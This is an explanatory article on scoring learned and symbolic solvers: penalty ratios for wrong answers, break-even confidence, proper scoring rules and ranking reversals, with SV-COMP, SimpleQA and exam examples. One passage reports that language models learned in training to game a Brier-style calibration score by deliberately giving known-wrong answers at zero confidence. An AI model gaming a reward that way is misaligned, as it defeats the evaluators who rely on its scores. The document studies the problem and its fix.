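# Scoring wrong answers and non-answers when comparing learned and symbolic solvers

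## In what ways can a solver fail?

A solver is a program that takes a precisely stated problem and returns an answer, such as whether a logical formula has a solution, what the integral of a function is, or whether a piece of software can crash. For decades nearly all solvers were symbolic, which means they derived their answers by explicit logical or algebraic rules. Satisfiability (SAT) solvers, program verifiers and computer algebra systems are all symbolic solvers. More recently, researchers have applied learned solvers to the same problems. A learned solver gets its answers from a trained model, usually a large language model that takes the problem as text and generates an answer.

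To compare learned and symbolic solvers, an evaluator runs both on the same tasks and adds up points. Many tasks end in neither a right nor a wrong answer, because the solver runs out of time, reports that it cannot decide, or prints something unreadable. Symbolic solvers mostly fail in these ways, while learned solvers mostly fail by answering wrongly, so the points given for each kind of failure can determine which solver looks better.

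### One loop and what can come back

Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, asked language models whether C programs always halt. Their prompt contained a worked example that comes down to this:

```
int x = any_integer();
while (x % 2 == 0) {
    x = x + 2;
}
return 0;
```

The solver must decide whether the program halts on every input. If `x` starts odd, the program skips the loop and halts. If `x` starts even, adding 2 keeps it even and the loop never ends, so the right answer is no. A solver can produce any of the following.

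| Outcome | What comes back |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | "Does not always halt", with evidence that passes a check |
| Correct verdict, failed evidence | "Does not always halt", with evidence that a checker rejects |
| Wrong answer | "Always halts" |
| "Unknown" | A report that the solver could not decide |
| Timeout or memory exhaustion | Nothing before the run hits its limit |
| Crash | An error code |
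| Malformed output | Text that does not fit the required format, so that no program can read a verdict from it |

The last four rows are non-answers, which leave the user without a usable verdict. Only "unknown" can be an abstention, a non-answer that the solver chooses. Evaluators often group abstentions with other non-answers. For example, *Status Report on Software Verification* (Beyer, 2014) uses the single label UNKNOWN for giving up, crashing and running out of time or memory.

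All of this happens in practice, sometimes on a single program. SV-COMP, the annual Competition on Software Verification, publishes the outcome of each run, and its table for one array program with a reachable error lists twenty runs. Three verifiers found the error. One declared the program correct after 0.11 seconds of computing and lost 32 points. One run was labelled "disqualified". The other fifteen gave no answer: six returned "unknown", four timed out, three ran out of memory and two ended with error codes.

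A solver is sound if it never gives a wrong answer, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Either property is easy to get alone. A program that prints "unknown" for every input is sound, and one that prints "always halts" for every input is complete but wrong about the loop above. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide the halting question for all programs and inputs, so a sound termination checker must be incomplete, leaving some questions unanswered however long it runs.

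Coverage is the share of tasks on which a solver gives a definite answer, right or wrong. The two programs just described have coverage of 0% and 100%. Real verifiers fall in between, often lower than an outsider would expect. UAutomizer won the overall C category of SV-COMP in 2026. Beyer and Strejček (2026) report in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* that it solved 16,550 of 36,402 tasks, gave another 736 correct verdicts whose evidence no checker confirmed, and gave ten wrong answers. It gave no definite answer on the remaining 19,106 tasks, more than half of the total.

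The evidence in the first two rows of the table is a witness, which a solver supplies with its answer so that another program can check it. For the loop above, a witness is a small graph of four program states and four steps. Two steps declare `x` and give it a value, the third enters the loop on the assumption that `x` is even, and the fourth runs `x = x + 2` and returns to the loop's head. A validator checks that a real execution could repeat that cycle for ever. If the graph assumed an odd `x`, the verdict would still be right, but the witness would describe a path that no execution can take. Correct verdicts with invalid witnesses are common. In the tests by Sultan and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote no badly formatted witnesses, but only about 41% of its correct "does not always halt" verdicts came with a witness that passed. The models did not have to supply a witness for "always halts", which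 is a claim about every input.

### Where the two failure patterns come from

A symbolic solver can give a verdict only after it completes a derivation. To settle a termination question, a verifier has to find either a cycle that some execution can repeat for ever or a proof that every execution ends, such as one based on a quantity that shrinks on each pass through the loop and cannot shrink indefinitely. For some programs, this search exceeds any practical time limit. Because the problem is undecidable, there are also programs on which a sound method would search for ever. Sometimes the verifier cannot start the derivation because it has no rules for a feature the program uses.

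In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) ran eight verifiers on a hard set of 912 C programs that implement neural networks or pieces of them. The correct answers were known, and each task had a limit of 15 minutes of processor time. The 7,296 runs yielded 793 correct verdicts (11%), 225 wrong ones (3%) and 6,278 non-answers. Of the non-answers, 2,704 were timeouts, 1,361 were "unknown", 1,154 were errors and 1,059 ran out of memory. The researchers attribute all the non-answers to the tool either running out of resources or stopping on purpose at something it did not support, typically a mathematical function. UAutomizer timed out on 754 of the 912 programs, while 2LS returned "unknown" on 894. The labels indicate the cause only roughly, since at least one tool, CBMC, prints an error code where others would time out. Verifiers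 did much worse on larger programs. The average verifier solved 42% of the tasks on single network layers, but less than 10% in every category of whole networks.

None of these obstacles stops a language model from giving a verdict. It builds its reply one piece of text at a time, and it can end with "true" or "false" even if its reasoning has gaps or involves an unfamiliar library function. Coverage is therefore close to 100%, and the model's failures show up as wrong answers. Sultan and colleagues told their models that an empty verdict carried no penalty and recommended it whenever the model could not decide with confidence. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, used it in 0.5% and 0.3% of their replies, respectively.

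This difference is only a tendency, and there are large exceptions. In the neural-network experiment, 225 of the 1,018 definite verdicts (22%) were wrong. The share was a quarter for CBMC and about two fifths for Pinaka, another verifier. Most of these wrong verdicts reported bugs that did not exist. Some of the errors came from the missing mathematical functions. When Manino and colleagues supplied ordinary C code for these functions, CBMC's definite verdicts on the 180 programs that call them dropped from 169 to 57, while its correct verdicts hardly changed. With more code to reason about, CBMC mostly failed by giving no answer instead of a wrong one. So how a tool fails depends on how it handles what it cannot model, as well as on the family it belongs to.

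Verifiers also have bugs. The same researchers help develop the verifier ESBMC, and when they ran its older versions on their benchmark, they saw a burst of wrong "safe" verdicts around 2022 and 2023. A faulty implementation of k-induction, a proof method that extends mathematical induction to program loops, had caused them, and nobody had noticed it until an earlier version of the benchmark came out. Wrong verdicts then fell from 295 to zero. The results for the following years look like a trade-off between coverage and soundness, with 162 correct verdicts and none wrong in 2024, 231 correct and ten wrong in 2025, and 114 correct and none wrong in 2026.

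Other verifiers besides ESBMC have faults too. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) compares six mature analysers on tens of thousands of programs and finds soundness or precision problems in four of them. *Benchmarking Software Model Checkers on Automotive Code* (2020) reports bugs in most of the verifiers it tests, including a CBMC fault that led to spurious counterexamples and witnesses that broke the format specification. *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (2026) uses fuzzing, which feeds a program randomly generated inputs, and finds inputs that crash the verifier VerCors, as well as bugs in the front ends of Dafny, VeriFast and Viper. Developers repair such faults once someone reports them, but Beyer and Strejček write that even the best tools in the 2026 competition give some incorrect results.

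Some wrong answers come from shortcuts that the designers took knowingly. PROTON, the leading termination checker at SV-COMP, looks for non-termination with a sound method and otherwise falls back on what Sultan and colleagues call "high-confidence" checks for termination, which suggests that the checks fall short of proof. The shortcut has done little harm. In 2026 PROTON solved 1,780 of 2,146 termination tasks, with 162 more correct but unconfirmed, and its only wrong answer was a false alarm. The analyser Infer, which the organisers ran without support from its developers, did far worse. It scored −131,447 on 14,375 tasks that ask whether a program can reach an error, an average of about −9 per task. Non-answers score zero there, so the negative total can only come from wrong answers.

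Outside software verification, the pattern can reverse. ICCMA's *Aggregated results by problem* covers a competition for programs that reason about networks of conflicting arguments. On one of its four problems, the symbolic solver pyglaf gave 1,975 right answers and 306 wrong ones, and timed out once.

Some language models abstain on some questions. GPT-4o, an older model without a separate reasoning stage, replied "unknown" 26% of the time in the termination tests. An evaluator can also impose abstention. Sultan and colleagues drew ten replies per program and accepted a verdict only if all the definite replies agreed, recording "unknown" otherwise. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of "unknown" from 0.3% to 8%, and that of Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, from 2% to 23%.

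### What each failure costs

A timeout is a nuisance for the person running the solver, but nobody mistakes it for a verdict. The usual remedies are to try another tool, allow more time, or cut the program down. An early "unknown" wastes less time. On the SV-COMP array program, one verifier reported "unknown" in under a second, while another took the full 900 seconds. Malformed output may need someone to look at it by hand, and a crash may mean a bug report, but both are also easy to recognize as failures.

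A wrong answer can be a false alarm or a wrong proof. A false alarm, such as "may run for ever" about a loop that counts to ten, sends an engineer looking for a bug that does not exist. If the solver also provides a witness, the search is short because she can follow the supposed infinite path and see where it breaks. A wrong proof, such as "always halts" about the loop with the even number, is dangerous because it gives the team no reason to investigate, so they ship the program and it hangs in use. SV-COMP deducts twice as many points for a wrong proof as for a false alarm.

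The practical harm from wrong answers is less certain than the penalties imply. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes fuzzing that found several soundness and completeness bugs in commercial equivalence checkers, which compare a hardware design with the C program it should match. Engineers rely on these tools to sign off chip designs, so a wrong "equivalent" verdict could let a design error into the manufactured chip. Yet the author, who finds such bugs for a living, is "not fully sold" on how dangerous they are. The harm depends largely on what other checks are done before the verdict is used. For example, a team that also tests its code has another chance to catch the hanging loop.

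Accuracy, the share of tasks answered correctly, does not distinguish between these kinds of failure, because a wrong answer and a non-answer both add zero. On the neural-network programs, CPAchecker gave 37 correct verdicts and UAutomizer 36, so they are practically tied at 4% accuracy. But UAutomizer also gave twelve wrong verdicts, while CPAchecker gave none. If each error deducts one point, CPAchecker scores 37 and UAutomizer 24.

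Accuracy also rewards guessing. Manino and colleagues point out that a verifier that picked verdicts at random would be right half the time. On 912 programs, it would get about 456 verdicts right, more than any of the eight real tools. The best of them, CBMC, got 371. If each wrong verdict loses a point, the random verifier's expected score falls to zero and CBMC's falls to 250.

Accuracy is the right measure when a user needs an answer to every task and a missing answer does as much damage as a wrong one. A score that penalizes wrong answers suits a user who can turn elsewhere when the solver returns nothing. The two kinds of measure can move in opposite directions for the same model. When Sultan and colleagues applied their voting rule to Qwen3-32B, its competition score rose from 225 to 2,895, but its F1 score on non-terminating programs fell from 0.78 to 0.59. F1 is related to accuracy,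 and here it counted each "unknown" as a mistake.

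## How sure must a solver be before answering pays?

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a non-answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses λ points. Call λ the penalty ratio. A solver has found a candidate answer that is right with probability p, and it can either submit the answer or abstain. Submitting earns one point with probability p and loses λ points with probability 1 − p, so the expected score is

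p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ.

Abstaining earns zero for certain. Answering therefore pays when (1 + λ)p is greater than λ, or

p > λ/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the break-even confidence. He, He and colleagues (2026) derive the same threshold in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* and then solve for λ. An evaluator who wants answers only above a target confidence t should set λ = t/(1 − t). For a target of 90%, λ is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

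| Penalty ratio λ | Break-even confidence | Expected score of an answer that is 80% likely to be right | Expected score at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.80 | +0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.60 | +0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | +0.20 | +0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.00 | +0.50 |
| 16 | 94.1% | −2.40 | +0.15 |

With λ = 0 the score is plain accuracy, so a wild guess can raise it but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the solver believes about the answer. They propose stating a target confidence in benchmark prompts and use the same t/(1 − t) formula for the penalty, but they print a penalty of 2 for a 75% target. The formula gives 3 for that target, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of two thirds.

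When the break-even confidence is already high, raising it further takes a much larger penalty. Increasing λ from 9 to 16 raises it by only about four percentage points. A break-even confidence of 99% requires λ = 99, so that one error cancels 99 correct answers, and 99.9% requires λ = 999.

Scores of +2 and −32 set the same threshold as +1 and −16, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the threshold. He and colleagues can therefore multiply all the points by 1 − t, which they do because the penalty t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 100%. A correct answer then scores 1 − t and a wrong one −t. Adding the same number of points to all three outcomes doesn't change the threshold either. An exam that gives one mark for a correct answer, a fifth of a mark for a blank and zero for an error has a break-even confidence of 20%. So does an exam that gives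 one mark for a correct answer and zero for a blank, and deducts a quarter of a mark for an error.

### Exams and cheque readers

Examiners used such penalties long before anyone applied them to solvers. As multiple-choice tests spread, critics complained that examinees could score by guessing, and test designers responded with the correction for guessing. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives the formula as R − W/(k − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and k the number of options per question. Blanks score nothing. The penalty ratio λ is 1/(k − 1), so the break-even confidence λ/(1 + λ) is 1/k, the chance of guessing correctly at random.

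An examinee who guesses at random on all 40 questions of a four-option test can expect 10 right and 30 wrong, for 10 − 30/3 = 0 points. If she can rule out one option on each of 15 questions and guesses among the other three, she can expect 5 right and 10 wrong on those questions, for 5 − 10/3 = 1⅔ points. The correction cancels the expected gain from blind guessing but still rewards partial knowledge. For years, test instructions told examinees not to guess when unsure, and those who obeyed lost points. Frary credits the psychometrician Frederick Davis with challenging this practice in 1967. By the late 1980s, almost all instructions encouraged examinees to guess once they could eliminate an option.

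Blind guessing scores zero only on average. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early manual on employment testing, warns that most guessers will score above or below zero on a true-or-false test where the formula deducts a full point per error. With 40 such questions, a blind guesser scores exactly zero about one time in eight.

The original argument for the correction assumed that examinees either know an answer or guess at random. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called this assumption "usually totally implausible", but found that under a different assumption the correction is clearly superior to counting right answers. The break-even formula holds for any p, so it does not need the know-or-guess assumption.

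A termination verdict also has two options, so the correction for guessing would set λ = 1. SV-COMP uses a ratio of 16, which is much more than is needed to cancel the expected gain from guessing. At that ratio, even a verdict with a 90% chance of being right lowers the expected score.

C. K. Chow reached the general rule from engineering, in papers of 1957 and 1970 that IEEE Press' *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints. He was working on machines that read characters printed on cheques and other business documents. If a smudged character could be a 4 or a 9, the machine could pick one or reject the character and leave it for a person to inspect. Chow assigned a cost w_c to a correct reading, w_r to a rejection and w_m to a misreading. The cheapest policy is to accept the most probable character if its probability reaches

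(w_m − w_r)/(w_m − w_c)

and to reject it otherwise. With costs of −1 for a correct reading, 0 for a rejection and λ for a misreading, this becomes λ/(1 + λ). Chow also proved that no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rate of rejection.

Chow's 1970 paper includes an example that illustrates what is lost by being cautious. Two characters are equally likely, and each produces a measurement that follows a bell curve. If the centres of the two curves are two standard deviations apart, his formulas give the following results.

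| Penalty ratio λ | Correct | Wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 6% | 27% |
| 9 | 46% | 2% | 52% |
| 16 | 35% | 1% | 64% |

The first rejections lose few correct readings for each error they remove, because they fall on characters that are nearly as likely to be misread as read correctly. Later rejections lose many more. For example, moving from λ = 9 to λ = 16 removes about one error per hundred characters and loses eleven correct readings.

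### Two verdicts and a witness

In termination checking, SV-COMP gives +2 for a correct "terminates" and −32 for a wrong one, but +1 for a correct "does not terminate" and −16 for a wrong one. If p is the probability that the verdict is right, the expected scores are as follows.

- For "terminates", 2p − 32(1 − p) = 34p − 32, which is positive when p > 32/34, or 94.1%.
- For "does not terminate", p − 16(1 − p) = 17p − 16, which is positive when p > 16/17, or 94.1%.

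The reward and penalty are both twice as large for "terminates" as for "does not terminate", but the penalty is 16 times the reward in both cases, so the threshold is the same. A solver should report "terminates" if the chance of termination is above 94.1%, "does not terminate" if it is below 5.9%, and "unknown" otherwise.

This calculation assumes that a correct verdict always earns its points. Suppose instead that "does not terminate" needs a witness, and that a correct verdict scores zero if the validator rejects the witness. Take a pass rate of 40%, close to GPT-5's in the termination tests. Of every 100 correct verdicts, 40 earn a point and 60 earn nothing, so a correct verdict is worth 0.4 points on average. A wrong verdict still loses 16. The expected score becomes

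0.4p − 16(1 − p) = 16.4p − 16,

which is positive when p > 16/16.4, or 97.6%. Failed witnesses have raised the effective penalty ratio from 16 to 16/0.4 = 40. At 97% confidence, a "terminates" verdict has an expected score of +0.98, while a "does not terminate" verdict has an expected score of −0.09 and the solver should withhold it.

If only 10% of the witnesses passed, the threshold would be 99.4%. A solver can avoid the problem by running the validator on its own witness before it answers and submitting only verdicts whose witnesses pass. Each of these verdicts is worth a full point and, if the validator is reliable, is almost certainly right.

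### Why 95% and 99.9% earn the same

A penalty ratio of 16 only separates answers above 94.1% confidence from answers below it. A verdict at 95% confidence and a verdict at 99.9% both earn one point if right and lose 16 if wrong. In the formula given by *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026), the confidence affects the loss at any single threshold only by falling above or below it. Below the threshold, the solver returns "unknown" whether it is 94% confident or has no answer at all. These differences may matter a great deal to a user. If the confidences are accurate, 1,000 verdicts at 95% contain about 50 errors, compared with about one at 99.9%.

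To reward that information, the evaluator has to ask the solver for a probability and score the number. Let c be the confidence that the solver states. The obvious idea is to charge 1 − c for a right answer and c for a wrong one, but it backfires. The expected charge is

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c = p + c(1 − 2p),

which falls as c rises whenever p is above one half. A solver that is 60% sure would do best by stating 100%.

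A scoring rule is proper if the honest statement, c = p, gives the best expected score. Under the Brier score, the penalty is (1 − c)² for a right answer and c² for a wrong one, so the expected penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c². Its derivative with respect to c is 2(c − p), so it is lowest at c = p. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, and the expected penalty is also lowest at c = p. Bickel (2010), in *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education*, describes exams based on this principle, in which students give a probability to every option instead of ticking one.

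| Stated confidence | Brier charge if right | Brier charge if wrong | Logarithmic charge if right | Logarithmic charge if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.051 | 3.00 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

The Brier score barely separates these two confidences. The logarithmic score more than doubles the penalty for an error, and it penalizes a solver infinitely for being wrong at 100% confidence. This is a problem for symbolic solvers, which usually give verdicts without probabilities. If an evaluator treats every verdict as a claim of certainty, a single wrong verdict caused by a bug is enough to give a verifier that infinite penalty.

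Scoring only the stated confidence also ignores whether the solver solved anything. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, point out that some such scores reward deliberate failure. Under the Brier score, for example, a solver can get a perfect result by submitting an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. Their training experiments show that language models can learn to do this on some questions. Adding one point for a correct answer, as Damani and colleagues had proposed, removes this incentive. With stated confidence c, a right answer then scores 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one scores −c². A solver that honestly states its probability p of being right expects p² points, so a better chance of being right always raises its expected score.

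### Averaging over every threshold

Averaging the penalty rule over hypothetical users whose thresholds t are spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives the same combined score. Each user accepts the answer if the stated confidence c is at least t, and otherwise treats it as "unknown". With the rescaled points from above, a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one −t and a non-answer zero. Only users with thresholds up to c accept the answer, so the average over all users is an integral over t from 0 to c.

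- If the answer is right, ∫₀ᶜ (1 − t) dt = c − c²/2.
- If the answer is wrong, ∫₀ᶜ (−t) dt = −c²/2.

Doubling both scores gives 2c − c² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one. Since 2c − c² equals 1 − (1 − c)², this is the Brier score, taken as a penalty, plus one point for a correct answer. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive the same rule in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* from a slightly different scale, with +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) does the equivalent calculation for forecasts.

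The crowd of users with different thresholds also shows why a solver should state its true chance of being right. Suppose that chance is 95% and the solver states 99.9%. Users with thresholds below 95% still rightly accept the answer, and those with thresholds above 99.9% still rightly decline it. The exaggeration harms only users with thresholds between 95% and 99.9%, who accept an answer that is too risky for them. With a single threshold at 94.1%, the exaggeration doesn't lower the solver's score, because the answer would be accepted either way.

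A crowd with a different spread of thresholds produces a different score. Weighting each threshold by 1/(t(1 − t)) turns the two integrands into 1/t and −1/(1 − t), which integrate to logarithms and give the logarithmic score up to constants. (The integral has to start slightly above zero because the weight is infinite at zero.) *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes that this weighting favours thresholds near 0 and 1. The weight is 4 at a threshold of 50%, about 18 at 94.1% and about 1,000 at 99.9%, which is why the logarithmic score penalises false certainty so heavily. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses an adjustable family of weights, so a designer can choose whether to penalise overconfidence or underconfidence more heavily.

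Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score for a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted average over thresholds. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces this theorem to work by Shuford and colleagues in 1966, which Schervish generalized in 1989. Shuford came to the subject through exams, and *A Logical Analysis of Guessing* (Massengill and Shuford, 1966) works out the best answering strategy under six ways of scoring a test.

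A fixed penalty is the extreme case, with all the weight on one confidence threshold. It is proper only in a weak sense, because a solver can't score better on average by misreporting its confidence, but many dishonest reports would score just as well as the honest one. Under a strictly proper score, only the honest report is best, but the evaluator must choose how to weight all the thresholds instead of picking one. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) finds no obvious reason to prefer any particular strictly proper score over the others.

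### When the threshold misleads

The break-even rule depends on an accurate estimate of the solver's chance of being right. If the estimate is 95% and the true chance is 85%, then at λ = 16 each answer appears to gain 0.15 points on average but actually loses 1.55. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In termination checking, this could mean a higher threshold for whichever verdict the solver tends to overrate. Underconfidence also loses points. Frary cites studies in which examinees went back and answered questions they had left blank, and did better than chance.

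The probability must also be specific to the task at hand. A solver that is right on 90% of tasks loses 0.7 points per task if it answers everything at λ = 16. But suppose it is right on 99% of one half of the tasks and 81% of the other, and can tell the two halves apart. If it answers only the easier half, it gains about 0.4 points per task, averaged over all tasks.

Many symbolic solvers never calculate such a probability. Instead, their developers decide in advance whether to include a shortcut that does not prove its answers. At λ = 16, such a shortcut improves the score if more than 16 of every 17 answers it gives are right.

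The scoring rule must also be available to the solver or its builder. A model trained for accuracy learns to answer everything, which scores badly when wrong answers carry a heavy penalty. Frary argues that examiners should always tell examinees which strategy maximizes their score. Kalai and colleagues add that if the threshold is unstated, no single model will be best in general unless it is always right.

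Even a well-informed solver should follow the rule only if its goal is to maximize expected points. Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1992) show in *To Guess or Not to Guess* that, for a test taker with that goal, answering under the correction for guessing is never worse than leaving a blank. They find it very hard to advise anyone with a different goal. A risk-averse examinee, for example, may lose points on average by leaving blanks. *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests* still favours a relatively high penalty because, in its simulations, the harm to such examinees is small compared with the measurement error that the penalty prevents.

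In a competition, the goal is often to finish first. Suppose λ = 16, one task remains and the only rival has finished. A solver that trails by half a point should submit an answer even at 30% confidence. The expected change in its score is −10.9 points, but abstaining guarantees second place. A solver that leads by five points should abstain even at 97% confidence, because an error would drop it to second place and a correct answer would not change its rank. Verifiers do not see the scores during a run, but a developer whose tool came second last year is similarly tempted to take risks when she decides which shortcuts to switch on.

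## When does a change of penalty reverse a ranking?

Take two solvers that have run on the same tasks. The first gave c₁ correct and w₁ wrong answers, and the second gave c₂ and w₂. Each scores c − λw, where λ is the penalty ratio. The scores are equal when

c₁ − λw₁ = c₂ − λw₂,

which rearranges to

λ = (c₁ − c₂)/(w₁ − w₂).

When one solver gives more correct answers than another but also more wrong ones, the two score the same at the tying penalty. This equals the first solver's extra correct answers divided by its extra wrong ones. The first solver leads if the penalty for a wrong answer is lower than this, and the second leads if it is higher.

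Suppose that on 1,000 tasks a learned solver gets 900 right and 60 wrong and leaves 40 unanswered, while a symbolic solver gets 780 right and none wrong and leaves 220 unanswered. If a correct answer adds one point, a wrong answer subtracts λ points and a non-answer scores zero, the two solvers tie at 780 when λ = 2, because the learned solver has 120 more correct answers and 60 more wrong ones. At λ = 1 the learned solver leads by 840 to 780, and at λ = 3 it trails by 720 to 780. Once λ passes 900/60 = 15, its score is negative, which is worse than that of a program that prints "unknown" every time.

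The learned solver gives 120 more right answers and 60 more wrong answers than the symbolic one, so two thirds of the net 180 extra answers are right. Two thirds is also the break-even confidence at λ = 2. Choosing a penalty above or below 2 therefore means deciding whether a batch of answers that is two thirds right is worth having.

### Rankings that no penalty can reverse

If the first solver has at least as many correct answers as the second and no more wrong ones, its lead is

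(c₁ − c₂) − λ(w₁ − w₂),

which cannot be negative for any λ of zero or more. The second solver may draw level, but it can never overtake.

A change of penalty can reverse a ranking only if one solver has both more correct and more wrong answers than the other, and hence higher coverage. Learned and symbolic solvers often differ in this way. A reversal is impossible in two common cases. If both solvers answer every task, the one with more correct answers has fewer wrong ones, so every penalty gives the same order as accuracy. If neither solver gives a wrong answer, the penalty doesn't affect their scores.

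*A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response* (Peñas and Rodrigo, 2011) gives results from a 500-question contest for question-answering systems. One Romanian system had 237 right and 156 wrong answers, and another had 236 right and 264 wrong. The first had more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so it ranks higher at any penalty. Of two German systems, one had 189 right and 311 wrong answers, and the other had 187 right and 230 wrong. The first ranks higher on accuracy by two questions, but it had 81 more wrong answers, so the two tie at a penalty of 2/81 of a point per wrong answer. A larger penalty, such as 1/40 of a point, reverses the order.

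### Changing the abstention policy

If the learned solver withholds its 100 least certain answers, and half of them are wrong, it has 850 right, 10 wrong and 140 unanswered. It then ties with the symbolic solver at λ = (850 − 780)/10 = 7 instead of λ = 2. At λ = 16 it scores 690 instead of −60. The symbolic solver still wins with 780, but withholding answers has narrowed the gap from 840 points to 90 without changing the model or its candidate answers.

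The gain depends on which answers the solver withholds. If it withheld 100 answers at random, it would lose about 94 right ones and only 6 wrong ones. The penalty at which the two solvers tie would drop to about 0.5, so abstaining would make the learned solver less competitive. Accuracy does not measure how well a solver recognizes its own doubtful answers.

A symbolic solver has an abstention policy too. If its developers made it guess at random between two possible verdicts on each of the 220 tasks it cannot settle, it would get about 890 right and 110 wrong. The original learned solver, with 900 right and 60 wrong, would then score higher at every penalty.

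The tying penalty therefore depends on the two sets of results being compared, which may not show each solver at its best. Of the three sets in the example, the learned solver's full set of answers scores highest when λ is below 1, its cautious set when λ is between 1 and 7, and the symbolic solver's set when λ is above 7.

### Accuracy, precision, F1 and errors first

Other measures also have to treat non-answers somehow, and they rank the same three sets of results differently.

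| Measure | Learned, all answers | Learned, 100 withheld | Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / unanswered | 900 / 60 / 40 | 850 / 10 / 140 | 780 / 0 / 220 |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Precision on answered tasks | 93.8% | 98.8% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.918 | 0.914 | 0.876 |
| Points at λ = 5 | 600 | 800 | 780 |
| Points at λ = 16 | −60 | 690 | 780 |
| Fewest errors first, then most solved | third | second | first |

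Accuracy is the chance that a solver correctly answers a task drawn from the benchmark. Precision is the chance that an answer is correct when the solver gives one, which is what an engineer needs to know when deciding whether to trust a verdict. But precision ignores non-answers, and Peñas and Rodrigo point out that a system could cheat by answering only one question it is sure of. It would score 100%, the same as the symbolic solver, which solved 780 tasks.

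F1 combines the two, as the harmonic mean of accuracy and precision. With n non-answers it comes to

F = 2c/(2c + 2w + n).

A non-answer counts once in the denominator of F1, as an unsolved task. A wrong answer counts twice, as both an unsolved task and a false statement. F1 suits someone who wants a single summary of how much a solver solves and how often its answers are right, but who hasn't decided how heavily to penalize errors.

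Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, use F1 for SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. They also identify a weakness: F1 always rewards a guess with a better than even chance of being right. The exact threshold is lower still, at half the current F1 score. Answering one more task, with probability p of being right, changes the expected score from 2c/D to 2(c + p)/(D + 1), where D is the old denominator, and this is an improvement when p > c/D. For the learned solver in the example, the threshold is 46%. The 100 doubtful answers were 50% right, so withholding them lowered F1 slightly, from 0.918 to 0.914. At λ = 16 the threshold is 94%, and withholding the same answers gained 750 points. This difference in thresholds is how voting could raise a model's competition score and lower its F1 in the termination tests by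 Sultan and colleagues.

F1 never rewards caution as much as a penalty of more than one point per wrong answer does, when a correct answer earns one point. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong and declined most of the rest. GPT-4o leads on accuracy and also on F1 (38.4 to 35.0). The two models tie when the penalty equals the gap in right answers divided by the gap in wrong answers, which is 9.3/24.7, or about 0.38 points. Claude therefore leads if the penalty is half a point.

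Wei and colleagues suggest a fixed penalty as an alternative to F1, for example λ = 9. At that penalty, none of their eight models, all from 2024, would score above zero. Claude 3 Sonnet would score highest, although it got only 5.7% of the questions right, because it declined three quarters of them. It would lose 168 points per 100 questions, compared with 390 for o1-preview, the most accurate model. When every score is negative, the ranking mostly reflects how seldom each model answered, and a program that never answers would rank first with a score of zero.

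Ranking by fewest errors first, and then by most tasks solved, suits a user for whom no number of solved tasks makes up for one more error. It is equivalent to setting λ above the number of tasks, so that one error outweighs any lead in correct answers. In the example, any λ above 7 puts the three sets of results in the same order as this rule does. But the rule places the program that always prints "unknown" ahead of the cautious learned solver, because the program makes no errors and the solver makes ten. Under a points system, that happens only when λ exceeds 850/10 = 85.

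An evaluator can also write a penalty as a credit for non-answers, such as a fifth of a mark for a blank exam question. The credit equals the break-even confidence, so a non-answer is worth half a correct answer at λ = 1 and 0.94 of one at λ = 16. Peñas and Rodrigo derive the credit for λ = 1 and object that the half point is arbitrary. Their measure, c@1, sets the credit at the solver's accuracy. It gives the cautious learned solver 0.969, the symbolic solver 0.952 and the full set of learned answers 0.936, an order that none of accuracy, precision and F1 produces. The drawback is that an "unknown" earns 0.90 points when it comes from the learned solver that answers freely and 0.78 when it comes from the symbolic one, although it is equally useless to the recipient.

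### A real reversal: ICCMA 2019

One track of ICCMA, the International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation, concerns preferred sets. In a network of conflicting arguments, a preferred set is as large as it can be while its members counter every attack from outside and do not attack each other. A solver has to find one such set, list all of them, or decide whether a given argument belongs to at least one or to all of them.

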